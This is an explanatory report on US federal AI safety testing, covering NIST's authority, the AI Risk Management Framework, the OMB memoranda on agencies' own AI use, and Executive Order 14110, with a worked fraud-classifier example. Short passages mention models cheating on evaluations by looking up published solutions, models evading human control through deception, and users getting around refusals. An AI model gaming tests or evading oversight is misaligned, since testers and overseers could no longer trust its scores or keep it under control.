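# Federal Requirements for AI Safety Testing in the United States and the Role of NIST

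## How federal rules on AI testing work and what NIST is

Federal requirements for AI safety testing in the United States come from laws, presidential orders, White House budget office directives, government contracts and voluntary agreements. Most of the binding requirements apply to federal agencies and the AI they use. Companies that build AI for the public face far fewer. Congress has passed no general law requiring developers to test a model before release. The June 2026 presidential order on advanced AI does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

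The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, is involved in nearly all of this. It develops test methods, writes guidance on managing AI risk and houses a center that tests commercial models, usually by agreement with their developers. It has no general power to regulate those developers, but its guidance can become binding on a company through other agencies' rules and contracts.

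### What an AI safety test is

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a company's network. The tester builds an isolated copy of such a network, leaves a known weakness in it, gives the model standard hacking tools and tells it to fetch a particular file. A script checks whether the model retrieved it. If the model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, it has a 30 percent success rate on this task under these conditions.

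Interpreting a test score requires knowing the test conditions. Commercial models have safeguards that make them refuse many harmful requests, so a test with the safeguards on measures what a member of the public could get from the model, while a test with them off comes closer to measuring what the model can do. A low score does not rule out success in real use. If a model fails all 100 attempts, a common statistical rule of thumb puts its true success rate anywhere up to about 3 percent, so an attacker who can run it thousands of times might still succeed. A high score can overstate a model's ability, since a model with internet access might look up a published solution instead of finding the weakness on its own. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the agency's AI testing unit, has published research on cheating in evaluations.

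A structured test of this sort is called an evaluation. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm, adapting their approach as they go. In the network example, a red team might spend a week trying to persuade the public version of the model, with its safeguards in place, to carry out an attack. One success shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens. An audit examines the organization. The auditor would check whether the developer ran 100 attempts, reported all of them, and followed its own policy on what to do with a model that scores 30 percent. A standard sets out in writing how such work should be done. It might specify the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring, so that two laboratories get comparable results.

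A framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, covers testing in one section and internal audit and independent challenge in another.

Some evaluations, called "uplift" studies, measure how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful. Researchers might give 20 volunteers a model and another 20 only a search engine, assign both groups the same laboratory-planning task, and compare their success rates. If 9 succeed with the model and 4 without it, the measured uplift is 25 percentage points, though the error bars are wide for groups that small. The Center asked for public comment on draft guidance for such studies in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

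### Six kinds of federal instrument

How much force a testing rule has depends on the instrument that carries it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (an act of Congress) | Whomever it names: agencies, companies, individuals | The agency that Congress puts in charge, and the courts | Congress amends or repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
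| Regulation (an agency's rule under a statute) | People and firms within the agency's statutory reach | The agency, through inspections, orders or fines, and the courts | The agency makes a new rule, normally after public notice and comment; a court sets it aside; Congress overrides it |
| Executive order | Executive agencies; private firms only where existing law lets the president reach them | The president, through White House staff and agency heads | A president revokes it by signature; a court blocks it; Congress legislates over it |
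| OMB memorandum (a directive from the White House Office of Management and Budget) | Executive agencies | OMB, through budget review and reporting demands | OMB replaces or withdraws it |
| Procurement clause | The contractor that signs | The agency that buys, which can withhold payment or end the contract | The parties amend it, the contract ends, or the agency drops the clause from later contracts |
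| Voluntary agreement | The parties, within its terms | Mostly the parties themselves | Either side leaves as the terms allow, or the agreement lapses |

A new president can rescind an earlier president's executive order on AI. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, directing NIST, among other things, to write guidelines on generative AI. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, but this did not automatically undo the work agencies had done under it. According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, a second order, dated January 23, directed a review of that work for anything inconsistent with the new policy. NIST's generative AI guidance, published in July 2024, was still on the agency's website in 2026.

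A statute is harder to change. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense authorization act, which contained most of NIST's current AI duties, for reasons unrelated to them. Congress overrode the veto, and the provisions have remained law under both presidents since.

An executive order also cannot rewrite a statute. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). NIST renamed its web pages and its testing center, but the statute that gives NIST its AI work will still say "artificial intelligence" until Congress changes it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using the old term more than two months after the signing.

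Federal rules for agencies usually reach companies through procurement. OMB has no authority to give orders to AI developers, but it can tell agencies what terms to put in their contracts, and a developer that takes a contract must do the testing its terms require. Contract terms do not impose testing on firms that sell nothing to the government.

Voluntary agreements lack even that commercial incentive, at least formally. NIST can sign them because Congress lets it enter contracts and cooperative research arrangements. A developer that signs accepts the terms, but no law requires it to sign.

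### NIST's measurement work and the limits of its power

NIST originated in a 1901 act of Congress. Most of its work is unrelated to AI. It calibrates instruments, keeps official time, accredits laboratories and sells reference materials, which are samples of precisely known composition that laboratories use to check their equipment. This work is meant to ensure that two parties who measure the same thing get the same answer.

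AI testing is far from standardized. Laboratories give models different tools and numbers of attempts, and a model trained on a test's questions will score better than it should. Using test data that developers have not seen helps prevent these inflated scores. In July 2026 NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

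NIST cannot make anyone take part. The main law on its AI work, section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, does not authorize it to demand a model from a developer, inspect a company, block a release or impose a fine. Its older powers over products are similarly limited. In a list of NIST's statutory authorities, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes NIST as requesting that manufacturers participate in voluntary product standards. NIST scientists lack the supervisory power that bank examiners from the OCC have.

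Gross (2025), in *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation*, found that without federal AI regulations, companies often turned to NIST's guidelines for common language. Companies use the guidelines voluntarily and can drop them at any time.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standard gains legal force when someone with legal authority cites it. A standards body, typically a private organization whose committees work by consensus, first publishes a test method for voluntary use. If an agency with authority to regulate an industry, or money to buy a product, then writes the method into a rule or contract, the regulated firm or contractor must follow it. The agency handles enforcement, and the standards body gains no new powers.

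The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" to carry out their policies. (President Clinton signed it on March 7, 1996, according to NIST's *NTTAA Reports*.) An agency may use other standards if compliance would conflict with other law or be impractical, but its head must then send OMB an explanation, and OMB reports those explanations to Congress each year. The act's definition of technical standards includes performance targets, design specifications and "related management systems practices", so a standard for how a company runs its testing program could qualify, as could a standard for the test itself.

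Circular A-119, which the Office of Management and Budget last revised in 2016, contains the working instructions for agencies on using standards. It keeps "a strong preference" for consensus standards over ones unique to government, in both regulation and procurement, and lets each agency decide how much risk is acceptable.

Agencies may use other standards where no suitable consensus standard exists, and there is often none for the newest kinds of model tests. For example, an agency that wanted to require an uplift study in late 2026 would have had only a draft from the Center to cite.

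The circular is also neutral on who checks compliance. In principle, an agency can accept either a supplier's own declaration that it meets a standard or a certificate from an outside body, depending on the agency's needs. A rule can therefore cite an excellent test method and still let the developer assess its own compliance.

A regulation normally cites a particular edition of a standard, and a newer edition has no force under that regulation until the agency updates the reference. The circular asks agencies to review these references every three to five years. That interval is reasonable for electrical fittings but slow for AI, where NIST's main guidance document needed replacing within four years.

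The act favors standards that consensus bodies develop or adopt. NIST is a government agency, so its publications do not qualify on their own. Part of NIST's job is therefore to bring its methods to those bodies, where its staff serve on committees alongside other members. An agency can still cite a NIST document directly when it has the authority to do so.

### The AI duties that Congress gave NIST

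The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021 as Division E of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. Its section on NIST distinguishes between what the agency "shall" do and what its director "may" do, which matters for testing.

The act requires NIST to advance frameworks, standards, guidelines and methods for AI. NIST must support technical standards for trustworthy systems, including standards "by which to test for bias" in training data and applications, and take part in developing AI standards generally. The act gave the director one year to produce guidance on voluntary data sharing and best practices for documenting the datasets that train AI systems, and two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework, which the director must then update periodically.

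The activities closest to safety testing are optional. The director may support research on safety and robustness, including how well systems withstand adversarial attacks, and on auditing mechanisms and benchmarks. In August 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act added permission to set up testbeds that examine the conditions under which AI systems fail or malfunction. The section does not require NIST to test any commercial models. An administration could tell the agency to stop these activities without breaking this law, or to do much more under the permissions it already grants.

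The section authorized $64 million for this work in fiscal 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, the last year on its schedule, for a total of about $391 million. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriation.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

On January 26, 2023, NIST published the framework that Congress had asked for. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for any organization that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It describes what makes a system trustworthy (validity and reliability, safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy and the management of harmful bias) and groups the work of achieving this into four functions.

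An agency that wants AI to sort disability claims would use *govern*, which applies at every stage, to decide who answers for the system and who may switch it off. Under *map*, it would write down what the system is for, who will use it and whom a mistake would hurt. Under *measure*, which covers testing, it might run the system on several thousand old claims and compare its error rates for different groups of applicants. Under *manage*, it would then decide whether to fix the system, add a human reviewer, accept the remaining risk or abandon the project.

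The framework sets no passing score. Each organization decides how much risk it will tolerate, so two organizations can follow the same four functions, get the same test results and make opposite decisions. That flexibility suits a document meant for every sector. It also means that a contract requiring a vendor to "follow the AI RMF" would require the vendor to go through a process but would do little to specify how safe the product has to be.

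NIST has supplemented the framework with narrower documents called profiles. It released one on generative AI on July 26, 2024, and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes that profile as a guide for operators of critical infrastructure.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration tasked NIST with removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. On December 9, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The graphic on the announcement still shows the same four functions. The 2023 text remains the latest completed version.

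### From 2019 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | An executive order directs NIST to plan federal engagement in AI technical standards |
| December 3, 2020 | A further order sets principles for federal agencies' own use of AI |
| January 1, 2021 | The National AI Initiative Act becomes law |
| August 9, 2022 | The CHIPS and Science Act adds AI testbeds to NIST's powers |
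| January 26, 2023 | NIST releases AI RMF 1.0 |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 |
| April 2025 | OMB issues new memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute, NIST's testing unit, becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| July 23, 2025 | The AI Action Plan gives NIST a long list of tasks, including evaluation of national security risks in frontier models |
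| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump orders agencies to say "Super Intelligence"; technology executives sign a separate accord |
| November 24, 2026 | The Center, by now CAISSI, seeks comment on draft guidance for uplift studies |
| December 9, 2026 | NIST releases the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 |

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains the official text of the June 2026 order. Compton (2026) reported the executives' agreement in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

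These events reflect five competing views of who should test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Some people want the president to compel developers to test their models and report the results, as Executive Order 14110 did for the largest models. Others want a standards body to do the testing by agreement, as the Center does. People who see the models mainly as a national security matter want security agencies to test them under classification, and Executive Order 14409 moves in that direction. Many in the industry think companies know their own models best and should test them themselves. Others want Congress to require testing by law, though bills differ in how far they go. An April 2026 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) opens its title on standards and testing with a section on the Center.

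## What agencies must test before they use AI themselves

OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test an AI system before they rely on it for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It sets no passing score, and the agency that wants the system also runs the tests, reviews the results and accepts the remaining risk. Separate rules cover national security systems.

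### The statutes behind the OMB rules

The memorandum is based on two acts of Congress, neither of which imposes a general duty to test. Both appear as notes in Title 40 of the U.S. Code. The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave OMB 270 days to send agencies a memorandum on buying and using AI, including best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Each agency then has 180 days to publish a plan for following the memorandum, or a statement that it does not use AI and does not expect to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years, so a new administration can rewrite the guidance but cannot lawfully leave agencies without any.

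The 270 days ran out in September 2021. OMB issued the memorandum in March 2024, two and a half years late.

The Advancing American AI Act, which became law in December 2022, requires agencies to keep an inventory of the tasks for which they use or plan to use AI, and to publish as much of it as the law allows. The inventories began with an executive order late in the first Trump administration, according to FedScoop, a news site on federal technology. The act also told OMB to develop a way of ensuring that AI contracts follow its guidance, and to consult NIST's director, among others, on securing the systems against misuse and tampering. The act's most specific language on testing concerns four pilot projects, whose agencies had to plan for problems in how the systems were trained and tested.

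The act exempts intelligence agencies entirely, and it exempts the Defense Department from the inventory. Its inventory and contract provisions expire after five years, around the start of 2028, unless Congress extends them.

OMB supplied the testing requirement itself. When it put a draft out for comment in late 2023, one commenter doubted that it had the power to make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which replied to 208 submissions, cited both acts and OMB's older authority over agencies' information technology. OMB relied partly on a clause in the Advancing American AI Act that lets its director address "any other issue or concern" relevant to the appropriate use of AI and the protection of government data. That clause expires in December 2027, but the older authority has no such end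 date, so the rules could probably remain in force with somewhat weaker legal support.

### What changed between the 2024 and 2025 rules

OMB memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), divided consequential AI into two categories. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person's or organization's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

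On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which merged the two categories into "high-impact AI". The new definition keeps the "principal basis" test and covers most of the same areas, though it no longer lists the environment. It applies whether or not a person oversees the decision.

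| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses presumed to be covered | Two lists of 14 purposes, where AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | One list of 15 categories, where AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Minimum practices | 9 for all covered AI, plus 6 for rights-impacting AI | 7 |
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Testing and risk plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
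| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No explicit requirement |
| Independent check | An agency office or board that was not directly involved in development | A reviewer inside the agency who was not involved in development |
| Final sign-off | The agency's existing release or oversight process | A named official signs to accept the risk |
| Exempting a presumed use | Only the chief AI officer, after a written risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official", in writing to the chief AI officer; OMB can ask to see it |
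| Telling people about adverse decisions | Required for rights-impacting AI | No explicit requirement |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable, with exceptions that include fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| System that fails to comply | Stop using it until it complies | Safely discontinue it |

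The rules for waivers changed little between the two memoranda. An agency's chief AI officer, the senior official who coordinates its AI work, can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

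Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* correctly noted that structures such as the chief AI officers, agency governance boards and inventories carried over, but protections for people affected by agencies' decisions shrank considerably. M-24-10 required agencies to check whether a rights-impacting system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to stop using it for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Under M-25-21, agencies must record what the data contain about legally protected classes, plan for foreseeable harms such as unlawful discrimination, and watch for violations of civil rights law after launch. An agency could meet these requirements without comparing error rates between groups.

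A smaller change in wording may matter as much. M-24-10 presumed that a listed use needed the safeguards if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. M-25-21 applies its list only where the AI is a principal basis for the decision. A fraud score that helps an investigator choose which files to open would almost certainly have met the 2024 test. Under the 2025 test, a manager can argue that the investigator's own findings are the basis for any decision.

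M-25-21 also exempts pilot programs from the minimum practices. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer must certify and track it, and people who may interact with the system should be able to opt in or out when possible. The agency must still apply the practices where it can. The memorandum sets no numerical limits on scale or duration, so an agency could claim the exemption for a three-month pilot in one office or a year-long pilot across a state.

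NIST has little role in these rules. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for practices beyond the minimum, and to include relevant NIST standards in generative AI contracts. The current memorandum, M-25-21, does not mention the framework, though agencies can still use it.

M-25-21 was still the working rule in autumn 2026.

### What agencies must ask of vendors

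Agencies buy much of their AI, and a vendor may refuse to hand over its code, model or training data. Vought's memorandum, M-25-21, still requires the agency to test the system, either by querying the service and observing its outputs or by giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results. Giving the vendor the data is riskier, because the vendor then sees the test data and runs the test itself. The memorandum therefore recommends, but does not require, that agencies check that developers are not training their systems on known test data, and that they test purchased products in real-world conditions.

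A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, came out with M-25-21. It replaced the Biden administration's M-24-18, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. M-25-22 directs agencies to make an initial judgment, before signing a contract, about whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses. An agency that learns only after signing that it needs the vendor's test results may have no contractual right to them. The memorandum also calls for terms that let the agency monitor and evaluate the product during the contract, and it restricts vendors' use of nonpublic government data to train their commercial models. Each agency decides what evidence of performance is good enough.

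M-26-04, from December 2025, covers only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It carries out a July 2025 executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Contracts must commit vendors to two "unbiased AI principles": truth-seeking, which covers factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. At a minimum, agencies must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data (often called a "card"), guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can also ask how the vendor trained the model and how the model scored on bias evaluations. M-26-04 does not name a benchmark that a model must pass.

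In M-26-04, "bias" means slant in what a model writes, whereas M-24-10 was concerned with systems that make more mistakes about some groups than others. A chatbot could give even-handed answers on politics and still misread claims from people whose first language is not English. M-26-04 would not apply to a fraud classifier that produces only a score, because such a classifier is not a language model.

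### A benefits-fraud classifier, step by step

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 2 percent are fraudulent. A contractor offers software, trained on past cases, that gives each claim a fraud score and flags the claims with the highest scores. The agency first has to decide whether M-25-21 covers the software. OMB's definition of AI has no minimum level of complexity, so even a simple statistical model counts if it was trained on data. The definition excludes rules that staff wrote, such as flagging any two claims that share a bank account.

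The agency next decides whether the use is high-impact. M-25-21's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services", so the presumption applies if the flag is a principal basis for what happens to the claim. A flag that automatically suspends payment clearly meets that test, but officials might disagree about whether it does when an investigator reviews the whole file first. Suppose this agency treats the classifier as high-impact.

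It then tests the software on past claims whose outcomes it knows. The software catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claims. Over a full year, that would produce these results:

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The software classifies 94,900 claims correctly, for an accuracy of 94.9 percent. A program that never flagged anything would catch no fraud, but it would be right about all 98,000 honest claims, for an accuracy of 98 percent. An agency that compared the two on accuracy alone would choose the second program.

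Accuracy also hides what a flag means. Of the 6,700 people whose claims the software flags, 1,800 committed fraud, or about 27 percent. The other 73 percent are honest. This share depends heavily on how common fraud is:

share of flags that are correct = (0.90 × fraud rate) ÷ (0.90 × fraud rate + 0.05 × honest rate)

With fraud at 2 percent, the formula gives 0.018 ÷ 0.067, so 27 percent of flags would be correct. If the contractor tested the same software, with the same error rates, on cases that were half fraud and half honest, it could truthfully report that 95 percent of flags were correct. An agency that relied on that figure would badly underestimate how many honest people it was about to accuse, which is why the testing needs to reflect real conditions.

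A small sample can also mislead the agency. A random sample of 1,000 past claims should contain only about 20 frauds. If the software catches 18 of them, its measured catch rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. The agency needs far more known frauds to estimate the rate precisely. Its records also show only the frauds that someone discovered. If past investigators never looked at a certain kind of claim, the software will have learned that such claims are honest, and the test will count any fraud it misses among them as a correct answer.

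The overall false-flag rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 28,000 of the honest claims come from people who recently moved, and the software flags 10 percent of them but only 3 percent of the other 70,000. That makes 2,800 and 2,100 false flags, which add up to the same 4,900 and 5 percent average. Yet recent movers are more than three times as likely as the other honest claimants to be falsely flagged. If moving correlated with race or age, an agency under M-24-10 would have had to measure the gap and address it. An agency under M-25-21 would have good reason to measure it, since discrimination law still applies, but the memorandum does not specify the comparison.

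The agency uses the test results in an impact assessment, which must cover the system's purpose, its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. The assessment must also compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. If investigators currently pick claims at random, they find about 134 frauds in 6,700 reviews, while with the classifier they find 1,800 in the same number. A tool that is wrong about most of the people it flags can still be well worth using, provided that a flag leads to a review and not to a denial. At half an hour each, the 6,700 reviews take 3,350 hours, or more than a year and a half of one employee's time.

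A reviewer elsewhere in the agency then reads the assessment and writes down any concerns. M-25-21 requires these comments to go to the official who will accept the risk and sign, but it does not give the reviewer a veto.

Before launch, the agency must train the staff who will use the scores. In this case, the 27 percent figure is probably the most useful thing to teach them, since people tend to believe a computer that flags a claim as fraud. The agency must also arrange suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe. For example, it could keep paying flagged claimants until an investigator has looked at the file, so that a mistake doesn't delay their payments. People who lose benefits must be able to get a timely human review and appeal "when appropriate", which an existing appeals process can provide. Where appropriate, the public and the staff who use the system also need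 a way to send feedback.

M-24-10 added a requirement that agencies notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, and gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example. Without notice, an honest claimant can still appeal but may not know that a fraud score led to the decision, and so may not know what to contest.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, but a decline in fraud detection can be hard to notice. Suppose criminals learn what triggers a flag and the catch rate drops from 90 to 60 percent. The number of flags falls only from 6,700 to 6,100 a year, so staff may not notice. The missed frauds are all among the claims that nobody investigates, so the agency has to check a random sample of unflagged claims to find them. In a sample of 1,000, it would expect about 2 frauds while the software works well and about 9 after the drop.

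An agency must safely discontinue a system that does not comply with the minimum practices. If the system complies but performs poorly, the agency needs a plan to take it out of use until it is fixed, and must abandon it if the risks cannot be properly mitigated. The agency decides what counts as poor performance.

### What inventories and audits have found

The inventories are the main public record of how agencies follow these rules. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* compared the 2025 total with roughly 2,133 use cases at 41 agencies in 2024. Part of the change reflects how agencies count, since under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) they report some widely used commercial AI together and list other uses individually.

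Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses (about one in eight) as high-impact, according to GovExec (2026), a news site for federal managers. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of them, nearly half, including tools that summarize clinical data and a voice bot for its call centers. The department runs a large health system, so a high number is unsurprising. It may also have read the definition more broadly than other agencies did, but the totals can't show whether it did.

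These lists may be incomplete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories from fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. FedScoop found that agencies' 2025 plans for complying with M-25-21 varied widely in their approaches to high-impact AI.

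The deadline for the minimum practices passed in April 2026. FedScoop reported that one agency's only deployed high-impact system still did not meet all the requirements. The same agency had moved a records management system out of the high-impact category. The Energy Department also moved two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory out of the category, which freed them from the risk management requirements. Those decisions may well have been correct, because a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Still, an agency could comply by either testing a system or reclassifying it, and reclassifying takes much less work.

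The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no high-impact uses. The SBA's inspector general, an internal watchdog legally independent of management, disagreed with the SBA's assessment. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) described a September 2026 advisory on a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. The pilot was missing from the SBA's inventory, and the inspector general believed it met OMB's definition of high-impact. SBA managers said it did not, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

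The inspector general has the better reading of the list, which explicitly names fraud detection, although the managers might have argued that a flag only starts an investigation. Their case for the pilot exemption would have been weak, because the exemption requires the chief AI officer to certify and track the pilot. The advisory found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened the AI governance board that M-25-21 required by July 2025. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

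Official guidance on hiring contains a similar disagreement over scope. M-25-21 presumes that AI for "pre-employment screening" is high-impact when it is a principal basis for a decision. In an August 2026 memo, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, concluded that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). That could be right for a tool that summarizes résumés for a hiring manager who then reads them, but it is less convincing for a tool that ranks 2,000 applicants when the manager reads only the top 20.

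Both arguments depend on a person doing real work after the AI produces its output, and agencies may lack the staff for it. An information technology official at the Agriculture Department expressed that view in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). If the fraud agency in the example lost half its investigators, the software would still flag 6,700 claims, and each would get half the attention or wait twice as long. A system that was safe under the assessment's staffing assumptions might become unsafe even if the software stayed the same.

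### Why OMB lets agencies judge their own systems

Under these rules, an agency decides whether its own system is high-impact, tests it, reviews the test and accepts the risk. People objected to this arrangement before M-24-10 took effect. Some told OMB that chief AI officers would have too much discretion to waive the safeguards, and proposed limiting how long waivers could last or banning them. Others wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. Still others suggested a central approval process, modeled on or built into FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses the security of cloud services so that agencies can reuse the results.

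OMB kept the waivers but required annual certification and a public summary of each one. It declined to commit in advance to budget penalties, saying that the relevant statutes and orders did not specify them and that it had other means of oversight. On central approval, OMB argued that security controls are broadly similar across agencies, but the effects of AI depend on the task. A program that summarizes news articles needs different testing from one that summarizes applications for veterans' benefits, even if the software is identical. OMB also refused to write an exhaustive list of risky uses, saying that no list could cover everything the government does.

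The fraud example supports OMB's position on testing. With the same error rates, 27 percent of flags are correct when 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, but 67 percent are correct when 10 percent are fraudulent. A central laboratory would need the agency's own data to calculate either figure, and it would know much less than the agency about what happens to claimants after they are flagged.

The argument is a weaker defense of letting agencies decide whether the tests apply. Someone outside the agency could check that decision by reading a few pages about the system and how officials use its output. The SBA's inspector general reached a view on the loan pilot this way, without running the model. M-24-10 provided a modest version of this check by requiring agencies to report every exemption of a presumed use to OMB within 30 days, with supporting evidence. Under M-25-21, OMB receives this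 information only if it asks, although agencies must still publish summaries of these determinations. Neither arrangement catches a system that an agency leaves out of its inventory.

The people who make these decisions also have reasons to favor deployment. An April 2025 White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", and those officers also grant the waivers. M-25-21 tells agencies to let officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose people accountable for the program's results. Such officials know the work well and will have to answer for a failure, which is an advantage over a distant committee, but they may also favor deployment because they have a backlog to clear and a contract already signed.

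People harmed by a faulty AI system cannot enforce M-25-21 themselves, because the memorandum governs agencies' own conduct and creates no rights for the public. A benefits claimant can still rely on the Constitution, discrimination law or the statute behind the benefit, but would have to show that the agency violated one of these, and proof that it skipped a required test would not be enough.

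## The view that the president should compel developers to test and report

The OMB rules apply to AI that agencies use, so they do not cover a company that trains a powerful model and sells it to the public. In October 2023 President Biden tried to close part of this gap with Executive Order 14110, in which he directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report what they were training, how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests.

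The administration based its case on national security. A model might soon help someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon, or find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. Its developer would learn this first, because it can test the model for months before anyone outside the company sees it. Several leading developers had already promised the White House that they would strengthen safety and security, but a company can drop a promise when a competitor gets ahead. On this view, the government therefore needs a legal right to the information.

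The argument that developers are the first to learn what their models can do has held up well. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed in 2026 that developers increasingly know this weeks or months before the institutions that defend against misuse can prepare. Even so, no president has imposed a similar reporting duty since Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The models that the order covered

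*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, and works in a wide range of contexts. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

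For example, a model would qualify under the order if it made chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons substantially easier for non-experts to produce or obtain, enabled powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, or could evade human control through deception.

A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents still counts if the underlying model could explain how to make them. This makes sense for a security rule, because a thief who copies the model can often remove the refusals, and a patient user can sometimes get around them.

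The definition depends on abilities that a company can't confirm until it has trained and tested a model, but the administration wanted to hear about models while companies were still planning them. The order therefore applied the reporting duty to "potential" dual-use models and temporarily identified them by the amount of computing power.

### What NIST and the Energy Department had to produce

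Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to write guidance for developers. NIST had to produce generative AI companions to its AI Risk Management Framework and its guide on secure software development. It also had to start work on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

NIST's most important task for the reporting duty was to set guidelines for red-teaming, including procedures that would let developers, especially those of dual-use models, run these tests themselves. It also had to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to help make testing environments available.

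The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools. At a minimum, these had to detect whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. The order also called for tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of current systems, so that the tests would still apply to the next models. The department was a natural choice because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Checking a model's answer about a warhead may require classified knowledge that NIST's scientists and the developers lack.

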